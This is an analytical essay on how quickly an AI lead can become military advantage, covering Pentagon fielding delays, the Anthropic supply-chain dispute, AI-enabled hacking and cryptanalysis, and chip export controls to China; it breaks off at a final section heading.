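An army can't use a new AI model on the day its developer releases it. It first needs a contract, security approval, a connection to classified networks, and months of testing and practice. If these steps take too long, a rival can catch up and give its own soldiers an equally good model first. The American lead in AI models may therefore not produce better armed forces, although officials who want to protect that lead usually assume it will.

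### From release to a trained unit

Contracting causes the first delay in turning a lead in AI models into a military one. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its purchasing process. They wanted to negotiate terms, receive contracts promptly and revise the product along the way. Traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance, which suits a warship better than software that its maker replaces every few months.

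Next, officials have to approve the software for the network it will run on. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. A former defence official who took part in such work called it "arduous" (Nextgov, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). One agency finds the computing power and builds a closed environment for the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codes and electronic spying, looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

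Approval for one network doesn't carry over to another. Courtney, a naval officer, notes that a program cleared for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can run it on computers in the field. In May 2026 the Department of War announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would put their AI on its classified networks. Maven and some other secret systems were already using commercial models. But Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that in September a senior official still spoke of plans to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks.

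Data problems make it hard for one service to use another's model. A Navy model trained on sonar recordings is useless to the Army until someone retrains it on Army data, and the two services may label and store their data differently. Testers also need data that the developer didn't use in training. Each service decides for itself how much evidence it needs to approve a model. Courtney writes that if the Air Force approved a program that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would have to start again.

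Then people have to learn to use the model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn "a different skill". Finally, the unit has to change how it fights, because faster planning alone gains it little. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision, and warn that competitive pressure leaves less patience for working this out. There are no published figures for how long training and new tactics take, but they may well be the slowest steps.

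### The order to deploy within 30 days

In his January strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth complained about working with models that are "months or years old". He told the digital and AI office to make it possible for users to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also wanted offices to accept one another's security approvals. Courtney thinks the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive some rules, will help only case by case, after a project is stuck. The paper proposes a standing certificate that every service would recognise.

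The Pentagon has so far received some commercial models much faster than others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its GenAI.mil portal in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Some users had already tried it for several weeks in a preview. ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and the portal began offering ChatGPT on 31 August, 203 days later. Grok arrived the same day, nearly nine months after officials had signed an agreement for it.

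In August an unnamed Pentagon official gave a far better figure, saying in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The statement does not specify which network the model reached or how many people could use it. But the figures are compatible if a company's first product takes many months to approve and later versions are approved quickly. In that case the Pentagon may already be able to meet the 30-day target for suppliers it knows well, at least on unclassified networks.

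At the start of 2025 about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, Harper reports, 1.7 million had used the GenAI.mil portal and about half a million used it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure the same week, so officials are probably counting users in different ways.

But most of this is office work. Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, and OpenAI considers ChatGPT poorly suited to combat because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. The product can also be worse than the version civilians get. One official told Vincent that work which takes 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude takes four hours on government systems. At home, the official can connect the model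 to other programs and have it carry out whole tasks, so the complaint was more about access than about the quality of the models.

Computing power may become another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department doesn't have enough capacity for all the AI that people are adding to its systems, and that it needs to match the size of the model to the job.

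### How long a lead lasts in the field

The value of a temporary lead depends on the rival's delays as well as one's own. Suppose the leading country's companies release a new model today. Its forces have exclusive use of that level of AI from the day their own trained units can use it until the day the rival's trained units have something equally good. So:

months of exclusive use = rival's lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

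As an illustration, if the rival's companies need seven months to match the leader's model and its forces need another six to field theirs, the rival's units will have it after 13 months. A leader that fields its own model in one month therefore gets 12 months of exclusive use, but if it takes 18 months, its units wait five months longer than the rival's, even though its companies were seven months ahead.

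In this calculation, a month saved on approvals and training extends a military's exclusive use of a model by as much as a month added to the rival's lag. A defence ministry has much more control over its own approvals than over foreign laboratories, so it has good reason to fix those approvals first. But a military that already fields models within a month of their public release can save at most one more month this way, unless it gets them before release. After that, it can extend its exclusive use only by slowing the rival down.

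Real figures for the formula are hard to find. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 mostly run from four to nine months, but they are based on past models, and China may take longer than that to match a new American one. Nobody outside China knows the PLA's fielding time. If the lag were six months, and the American military needed six months for approval and six more for training, American units would get a period of exclusive use only if the PLA's fielding time were more than six months.

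The formula also treats a model as something a rival either has or lacks, although both sides keep replacing their models. A 12-month lead would therefore mean that the rival's troops are always using AI about as good as the leader's troops had a year earlier. That delay could matter a lot in hacking, where models have improved quickly, but hardly at all for a drone whose small guidance program already works.

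The lead must also coincide with an event it can influence, such as a war. If the chance of war in a given year were 2%, a 12-month lead would almost certainly pass without one. The leading state would then benefit only if its advantage deterred an attack or made a threat more persuasive, or if it chose to start a war while it was ahead.

### Money, organisation and skills

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, argued that which armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much organisational change it requires. Commercial uses for the technology can bring down its price. Armed forces find change easier if they spend more on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have had less time to build up habits and interest groups.

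The aircraft carrier required a lot of money and a lot of organizational change. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered it, but the United States and Japan made much better use of it in the Second World War. They learned to treat carriers as the main striking force of a fleet, while many British officers still saw them mainly as support for battleships. Few other navies could afford to follow. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive, but a country could add them to its forces with less reorganization. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing and spread mostly among newer groups, because it didn't fit the established methods of older ones such as the Provisional IRA.

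In Horowitz's theory, a first mover keeps its advantage longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive to adopt. Training a frontier commercial AI model is very expensive, but downloading an open-weight one is free, so a rival military may need little money to begin. Reorganising its staffs and changing how it promotes and trains officers would be harder. If AI spreads like this, the advantage will go to whichever military can reorganise itself, and a large, successful one with old habits may struggle. The PLA has fewer habits from recent combat to change, but its distrust of its own officers could make it unwilling to experiment.

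Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looked at whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly by spreading slowly across many industries, and that the number of ordinary engineers who can adapt them matters most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and Britain had many of the best scientists, but the United States pulled ahead largely because it trained many mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s many Americans feared Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States did better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

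On this view, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than how well thousands of companies and military units use models that are merely good. Ding has also argued that people overrate China because it does better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, America's lead in fielding AI would be larger than its lead in models suggests.

Ding's evidence concerns economic growth over decades, so it can't rule out a short military advantage from one exceptional model. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, since a new model needs no new wiring and can help write the software that connects it to older systems. The jump from 80,000 users to 1.7 million in under two years supports this. But an army can gain users much faster than it can change its tactics, and the benefits of electricity were delayed because factories were slow to reorganise.

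### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A country's best model may not be available to its own armed forces. In January 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", as Air University reports. His strategy required that, within 180 days, new AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon refused.

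Each side had a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work for every lawful order. On the supplier's side, AI can make surveillance lawful and cheap on a scale that legislators never considered, and a model that makes unpredictable mistakes is dangerous when nobody checks its decisions to kill. A supplier may also refuse terms it dislikes, as in other markets.

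Around the end of February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. This also ended a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The war with Iran was just beginning, and Maven relied on Claude. Removing the model took months. Emil Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier.

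The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which rested on two different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the Pentagon and called its actions "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic more widely (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it, though one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

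It is hard to say how much ability the armed forces lost. Michael, a party to the dispute, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also thought it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because the leading company can change from month to month. If several American companies are close to the frontier, losing one of them does the military little harm. For example, if the next-best supplier were two months behind the best one and China were seven months behind, the military would still keep five months of its country's seven-month lead.

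For some work, though, officials evidently thought no substitute was good enough. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban, because its senior officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. The United States was ahead of its rivals throughout, but replacing a working product used up part of its lead.

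### Could a lead be decisive?

Some people expect a lead in AI to give a country such a large military advantage that its rival could no longer resist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, then to take over weapons research and speed it up too. A country one or two years ahead in AI might then be decades ahead in military technology.

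Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would mean. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it, but he estimated that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Its technological lead consisted only of better sensors, guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

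The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War assumes that a lead of months in AI can become a lead of decades in weapons. With a seven-month lead, weapons research would have to run about 34 times faster than normal to achieve 20 years of progress before the rival caught up, and about 51 times faster to achieve 30. Factories would then have to build the weapons, and soldiers would have to learn to use them. In 1991, many coalition units had already trained with their equipment for years, and the coalition had months to move into position. Biddle's work suggests that so lopsided a victory also required Iraqi mistakes.

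Aschenbrenner would answer that AI could also design the factories and run robots in them. That can't be ruled out, and much less than 20 years of progress might be enough to win some wars. But machine tools, mines and test ranges are harder to speed up than research on a computer, so the first decisive advantage is more likely to come from software than from new tanks or aircraft.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, began with the possibility that AI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". Their examples were a cyberattack so complete that the victim couldn't retaliate in kind, AI that simulates wars well enough to transform planning, and highly advanced autonomous weapons. Mitre and Predd didn't forecast any of these. They pointed out that breakthroughs rarely change the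 military balance at once, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than getting it first. They still wanted governments to prepare, because nuclear weapons had been an exception.

### Why most leads don't last

Enemies find countermeasures. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. They had kept the method secret for more than a year because they feared the Germans would copy it, and the Germans had held back a similar one for the same reason. Within months, the Germans had new fighter tactics and a radar that the strips didn't jam. In March 1944 the British lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg, partly because of these changes and partly because of bad planning and a bright moon.

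Rivals can also obtain the technology themselves by spying, hiring people, reading published research or training their own models on a stronger model's outputs. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, far longer than any recent lead in AI, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American leaders had few bombs and few crews trained to drop them, and they didn't want another world war. A country that could copy its new weapon in days might do better, so a decisive lead seems more plausible with software than with bombs.

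The strongest protection for a country that falls behind is a nuclear force that can survive a surprise attack. Suppose it has 100 mobile missile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a missile from a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each launcher. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will soon let any country rely on such an attack, partly because the defender can use AI to hide and protect its forces.

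Aschenbrenner disagrees, expecting very advanced AI to find even quiet submarines and stop the missiles that survive. The arithmetic also assumes that the chances are independent, and they may not be. If one cyberattack could cut every launcher off from its commanders, adding launchers would give little extra protection. But an attacker can't fully test such a weapon in advance, and a country that fears one can keep its launch systems off ordinary networks or give local commanders authority to fire. Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its position in a limited war. An American or Chinese lead in AI could decide a fight over Taiwan while both countries' nuclear forces remained intact.

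### Mythos and the lead in hacking

Hacking is a good test of these arguments, because a software weapon needs no factory. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing its ability to hack, and offered it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

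The lead reached government users quickly. Current and former officials said in *U.S. military wants AI dominance* that they were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official thought giving up the model would be "unilateral disarmament". A spy agency can put a hacking model to use very quickly because it needs only a small expert team and doesn't have to retrain an army. The blogger scaling01 projected that China would match Mythos around March 2027. If that is right, and both countries' agencies need the same time to put a model to use, the Americans will have had about 11 months of exclusive use.

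It is less clear what the United States could do with the time a lead gives it. Both countries run much of the same commercial software. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw and publishes a repair, the repair also protects Chinese users who install it and removes a flaw that American spies might have used. Keeping the flaw secret lets the spies use it but leaves American hospitals and power companies exposed, and China's hackers might find it too. Those hackers had already broken into American communications networks and power grids without a model of this quality.

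A successful break-in is also far from enough to win a war. Hackers have to learn how an unfamiliar network works, stay hidden until they attack and do damage that the enemy can't quickly repair. Mythos may make each of these easier, but a strike that disables a whole country's forces would have to work against thousands of different systems at once, some disconnected from the internet. Public evidence suggests that Mythos provides a valuable and perhaps large lead in espionage and defence, but not that it could be used as a weapon to make China give in.

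### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, two American companies announced a discovery closer to a wonder weapon. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. British officials briefed by the United States confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

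A practical way to break a rival's codes could reveal its plans and the positions of its forces, and let an attacker forge orders. It would need no new weapons and hardly any trained users. It would also expose old messages, because spy agencies store encrypted messages that they can't yet read, and changing the code later can't protect those. The two companies haven't shown that their findings make this possible, but the findings are evidence that a lead in models can produce a secret military advantage without the long delays usual in fielding military technology.

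A countermeasure already exists, though. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Anyone can adopt those standards, including China, and the announcement gave every government a reason to hurry. Britain faced a milder version of this problem in the Second World War. It had been reading German submarines' messages, but in February 1942 the Germans added a fourth rotor to their cipher machine, and British codebreakers couldn't read the submarines' main cipher again until December.

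Two companies made such discoveries separately and at about the same time, so a third laboratory may not be far behind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser likewise argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Both companies plan to finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If China's laboratories were seven months behind and could find the same weaknesses, they would do so in about July, and any American network still using the old codes by then would be vulnerable to them.

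## Why do demands to keep a rival behind focus on computing chips?

Governments that want to keep a rival's AI behind their own focus on chips because they can withhold chips more easily than the other things AI development needs. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography required skilled researchers, huge collections of text and code, and data centres full of chips. Researchers change jobs, and anyone who obtains a file can copy it, but chips have to cross a border, where officials can stop them.

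Ben Buchanan, an American security scholar who later advised the White House on AI, called these inputs a triad in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020). He described machine learning as using computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published the same year, he complained that policymakers worried about data and algorithms but treated computing power as a boring commodity.

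Chips are easier to restrict than data or algorithms. Data are easy to copy, and China's government and companies collect plenty of their own. Algorithms spread through published papers, open-weight models and engineers who move between companies. But a country that wants twice the compute needs roughly twice the chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia and a handful of other American firms design the leading AI chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States can therefore affect most of the world's supply by persuading a few friendly governments to cooperate.

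The case for restricting chips requires both that they are easy to control and that a country with fewer of them ends up with clearly worse AI.

### What more compute buys

Around 2020, researchers found that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrated it with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in this example adds 20 percentage points, so a company that spent seven times as much as its rival would lead by about 17 points, while one that spent 10% more would lead by less than one point. Restrictions on compute therefore have to cut the rival's supply several-fold to make much difference.

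Better methods and hardware also reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. Amodei guessed that this cost falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a company with a seventh of the leader's budget could match the leader's current model in just under a year and a half, but the leader would have used the same improvements to train a better one by then. Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek's cheap models had made the restrictions pointless, arguing that companies spend such savings on smarter models and still want as many chips as they can get. If he is right, a shortage of compute delays a country from reaching a given level of ability but does not prevent it.

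Developers also need compute to find those better methods, because they test ideas by training models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter limits on China, claims that a lead in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage", since a company with more chips can run more experiments. The effect should grow as AI does more of the research. Its size is uncertain, because ten times as many experiments may not produce ten times as many good ideas.

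Running models also takes a large share of compute now. Recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents may work on a task for hours. Suppose one chip can serve ten staff officers at once. An army with 100,000 officers using the model would need 10,000 chips, or 50,000 if each officer also had four background agents. This affects the choice of what to restrict, because a rival that avoids much of the computing needed for training, either by stealing a model or by distillation (training its own model on a stronger one's outputs), would still need chips to run the result.

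### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years, American export policy allowed China to buy better chips as the best ones improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" that kept it a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Eighteen months earlier, the National Security Commission on AI had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

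The difference between these aims grows over time. Suppose the best chips double in power every two years, and call each doubling a generation. A rule that keeps the rival two generations behind always lets it buy chips a quarter as powerful as the best. If the government instead freezes the limit at a quarter of the power of today's best chips, the rival's chips will be a sixteenth as powerful as the best after four years and a sixty-fourth after eight, unless it learns to make better ones.

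Sullivan also wanted export controls to do more than stop a rival from catching up. He said controls could "degrade" an adversary's battlefield abilities over time, and that restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

The main restrictions on China followed three weeks later, the month before ChatGPT came out. According to Kannan and Rizvi (2022) in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*, the Commerce Department argued that advanced chips helped China's military make faster and more accurate decisions, plan operations, organise supplies and improve autonomous systems, including those for radar and jamming. It also said that China used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, Buchanan says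 that chips' uses in nuclear weapons and codebreaking justified the policy without any assumption about extremely powerful AI.

Officials can't tell when a lead is "as large as possible" or how much it is worth giving up to extend it, whereas they can check whether a rival is two generations behind. Buchanan, who wanted the most aggressive version, acknowledges that Sullivan had to weigh other concerns. He also says that a lead in compute only "buys us time", and that the United States gets no credit for the lead if its armed forces fail to use that time.

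### Computers and the Soviet bloc

The United States had tried to withhold computers from a rival before. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that agreed on which technologies to keep from communist countries. CoCom added computers to the restricted technologies in 1958 and lasted until 1994.

CoCom's members needed a number to separate harmless computers from dangerous ones. In 1984 they set a ceiling of 48 million on a measure called the "processing data rate", 50% above the previous limit. Some of IBM's 4300 machines probably fell below it, while a larger computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation could stay on the banned list, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, a press report from that year. American defence officials called the limit a "red line", but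 Commerce officials insisted that it only triggered closer scrutiny, as *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reported in 1985.

In the 1990s American officials used a different measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A House Select Committee judged in 1999 that China was using high-performance computers in its nuclear weapons work, and that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more were suitable, though not necessary, for designing warheads. An ordinary phone is now far faster than that. The National Research Council's *High-Performance Computing* had warned in 1994 that leading computers became mainstream within a few years. A fixed threshold therefore restricts more ordinary products over time, but raising it lets the rival buy better machines. Buyers could also combine several weaker chips that fell below the limit, as CEPA's *H200* points out.

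Historians disagree about what CoCom achieved. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno review the evidence in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo "probably" held back the Soviet military. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) argues that the controls played a critical role in the West's victory and that American economic dominance made them possible.

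Soviet agencies evaded the embargo by smuggling, spying and buying through other countries. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold them precision milling equipment that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. But the Soviet Union often wasted what it obtained. A truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be bidding for the same IBM computer, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the embargo from those of a badly run economy.

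China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was in most respects. Its companies are good at adopting and improving foreign technology, and it can retaliate by withholding rare earths and other goods that the rest of the world buys from it. But frontier AI requires chips in bulk, whereas a Soviet design bureau could gain a lot from one smuggled computer. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. That may be too optimistic, since Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 runs as high as the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s.

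### Who wants tighter limits

Politicians in both American parties have demanded tighter limits. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American outside Nvidia's circle who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members of Congress have proposed bills against direct sales, smuggling, chip rentals abroad and sales of chipmaking machines. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the military reasons for these bills but warns that American firms could lose foreign customers.

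The same committee had heard a fuller argument in June from David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) grants that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a determined government, but calls computing power its main "chokepoint". He cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

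Feith's military examples are weaker evidence than his figures on chips. He describes Israeli strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025 and a Ukrainian attack that hit strategic bombers with drones launched deep inside Russia. These examples show the value of precise intelligence and cheap drones, but not that the attackers needed a frontier model.

Anthropic's argument depends more directly on frontier models. It argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also reports that the PLA has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. It thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could extend the United States' lead from several months to between 12 and 24.

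Part of this argument depends on an army being able to field new AI abilities in "weeks, not years". A small hacking team may be able to do that, but the Pentagon took 203 days just to add ChatGPT to its office portal after announcing it. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit if they had fewer chips. However, Anthropic says its position has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, because it cut off firms linked to China's Communist Party.

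### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that the United States gains more when the world builds its AI on American technology. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told senators that Americans should still get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. In July 2025, he had said, "Depriving someone of technology is not a goal, it's a tactic," according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'we don't have to worry'*.

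Supporters of selling chips to China hope that developers there who write their programs for Nvidia chips will find it expensive to switch to Huawei's, so Huawei will earn less and improve more slowly. Some US officials agree, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said in 2025 that the United States should sell China chips a few steps below its best so that Chinese developers would come to depend on them. That policy is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. Sales also help pay for American research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion, or 13% of its total, and it spent about $13 billion on research worldwide. But when customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them the ones it would have sold to China, so refusing a Chinese order costs it much less than the order's value.

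Feith also replies that China would try to replace foreign chips whether or not it could buy them, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. Feith's other reply is that selling chips to Chinese companies helps them build models and cloud services that compete with American ones abroad. The first reply shows that China wants self-sufficiency anyway, but restrictions could still speed its progress, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a much stronger reason to put up with Huawei's early faults.

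Huang also denies that sales would help China's military. In July 2025 he said the PLA "simply can't rely on" American chips because Washington could cut off the supply (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips*, 2025). He compared this to how the American military avoids Chinese products (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*), and added that China already had "plenty of computing power" (Euronews, 2025).

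This is a good reason for the PLA not to design a missile around an American part that it will need for 20 years, but a much weaker reason to avoid American chips in a data centre, because chips already installed keep working after the supply stops. A company can also train a model on them in a few months, and the PLA can run the finished model on Chinese chips. PLA units have asked suppliers for Nvidia and AMD chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA bought servers from Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer.

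Huang's two arguments also work against each other. If the PLA avoids American chips because Washington might cut off the supply, Chinese companies have the same reason to avoid depending on them. Sales may still slow the companies' move away from American chips, since a company with deadlines this year may accept a risk that an army won't.

### Which military uses need a data centre?

Whether denying chips weakens a rival's forces depends on what those forces want AI for. The last column of this table gives rough judgements.

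| Military use | What it usually runs on | Likely effect of limiting large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone to a chosen target | A small chip on the drone | Very small |
| Recognising ships or vehicles in images | A small chip or a few servers | Small, but larger if the military watches whole oceans |
| Drafting plans and answering staff questions | Servers at a headquarters or in a data centre | Moderate, because an older model may be good enough |
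| Analysing intercepted messages and documents | A data centre | Large when there is a lot of material |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | A data centre running a frontier model | Large |
| Simulating nuclear weapons or missiles | A supercomputer, often without AI | Moderate, because older machines can do much of it |

The parameters of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, fill the memory of about eight Nvidia H200 chips. A drone's guidance model may have only a few million parameters and take up less space than a photograph.

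The computing needed for training differs even more. A 2023 order by President Biden set special requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That much training would take 30,000 chips a little over three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A small program that recognises vehicles might need 10¹⁸ operations, which one such chip could perform in 42 minutes, so no restriction on large purchases could prevent a rival from training it.

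### *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie's main objection in *The LLM Mirage* (January 2026) is that American officials have confused the compute behind a large language model (LLM) with the danger an AI system poses. They point out that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin chips with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Their Chinese example is Zhousidun, a collection of labelled images for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Zhousidun shows that someone was preparing data for a valuable target without needing a frontier model, though it doesn't show that China has a working weapon.

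Gupta and Reddie also think that compute limits are politically fragile. Because officials never defined the military harm they wanted to prevent, they had no fixed standard to apply when companies asked for looser rules. In 2025 the government withdrew one set of limits within four months, and in December it approved sales of H200 chips to some Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie want officials to first define the dangerous abilities, then test which combinations of data, algorithms and chips produce them, and then set export limits to match.

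Their proposal would be hard to apply to the systems that worry them most. If tests showed that a cheap chip could guide a weapon, officials would have to restrict a product that companies sell widely for robots and cameras. Tests on a new chip also show only what people have already learned to do with it, but a buyer may use it for years.

The best reply to *The LLM Mirage* is that restrictions on large data centres can be worthwhile without stopping every military use of AI. Anthropic says American agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and much of that work needs a large model. Hacking is the clearest case, since Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models when government testers asked them to attack browser software. A frontier model can also help engineers write software for small weapons, though an older open-weight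 model might do that nearly as well. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters, so they and the defenders of restrictions disagree mainly about how much of the military danger comes from large models.

This reply supports a narrower claim than officials usually make. Restricting large data centres could hold back China's hacking and intelligence analysis, but it would do little about the drones and missiles that might sink American ships in a war over Taiwan.

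Even for uses that need a data centre, the PLA would probably be among the last in China to run short of chips. ChinaTalk's central estimate gives China access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. If the government reserved 1% of these for the armed forces, they would have the equivalent of 28,000, enough to serve 280,000 officers at once if each chip served ten. Large numbers of hacking agents could need far more chips, but the government could also reserve more than 1%. Restrictions are therefore more likely to weaken the PLA by reducing the quality of China's best models than by leaving it without the chips to run them.

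## How do the restrictions on chips and computing power work?

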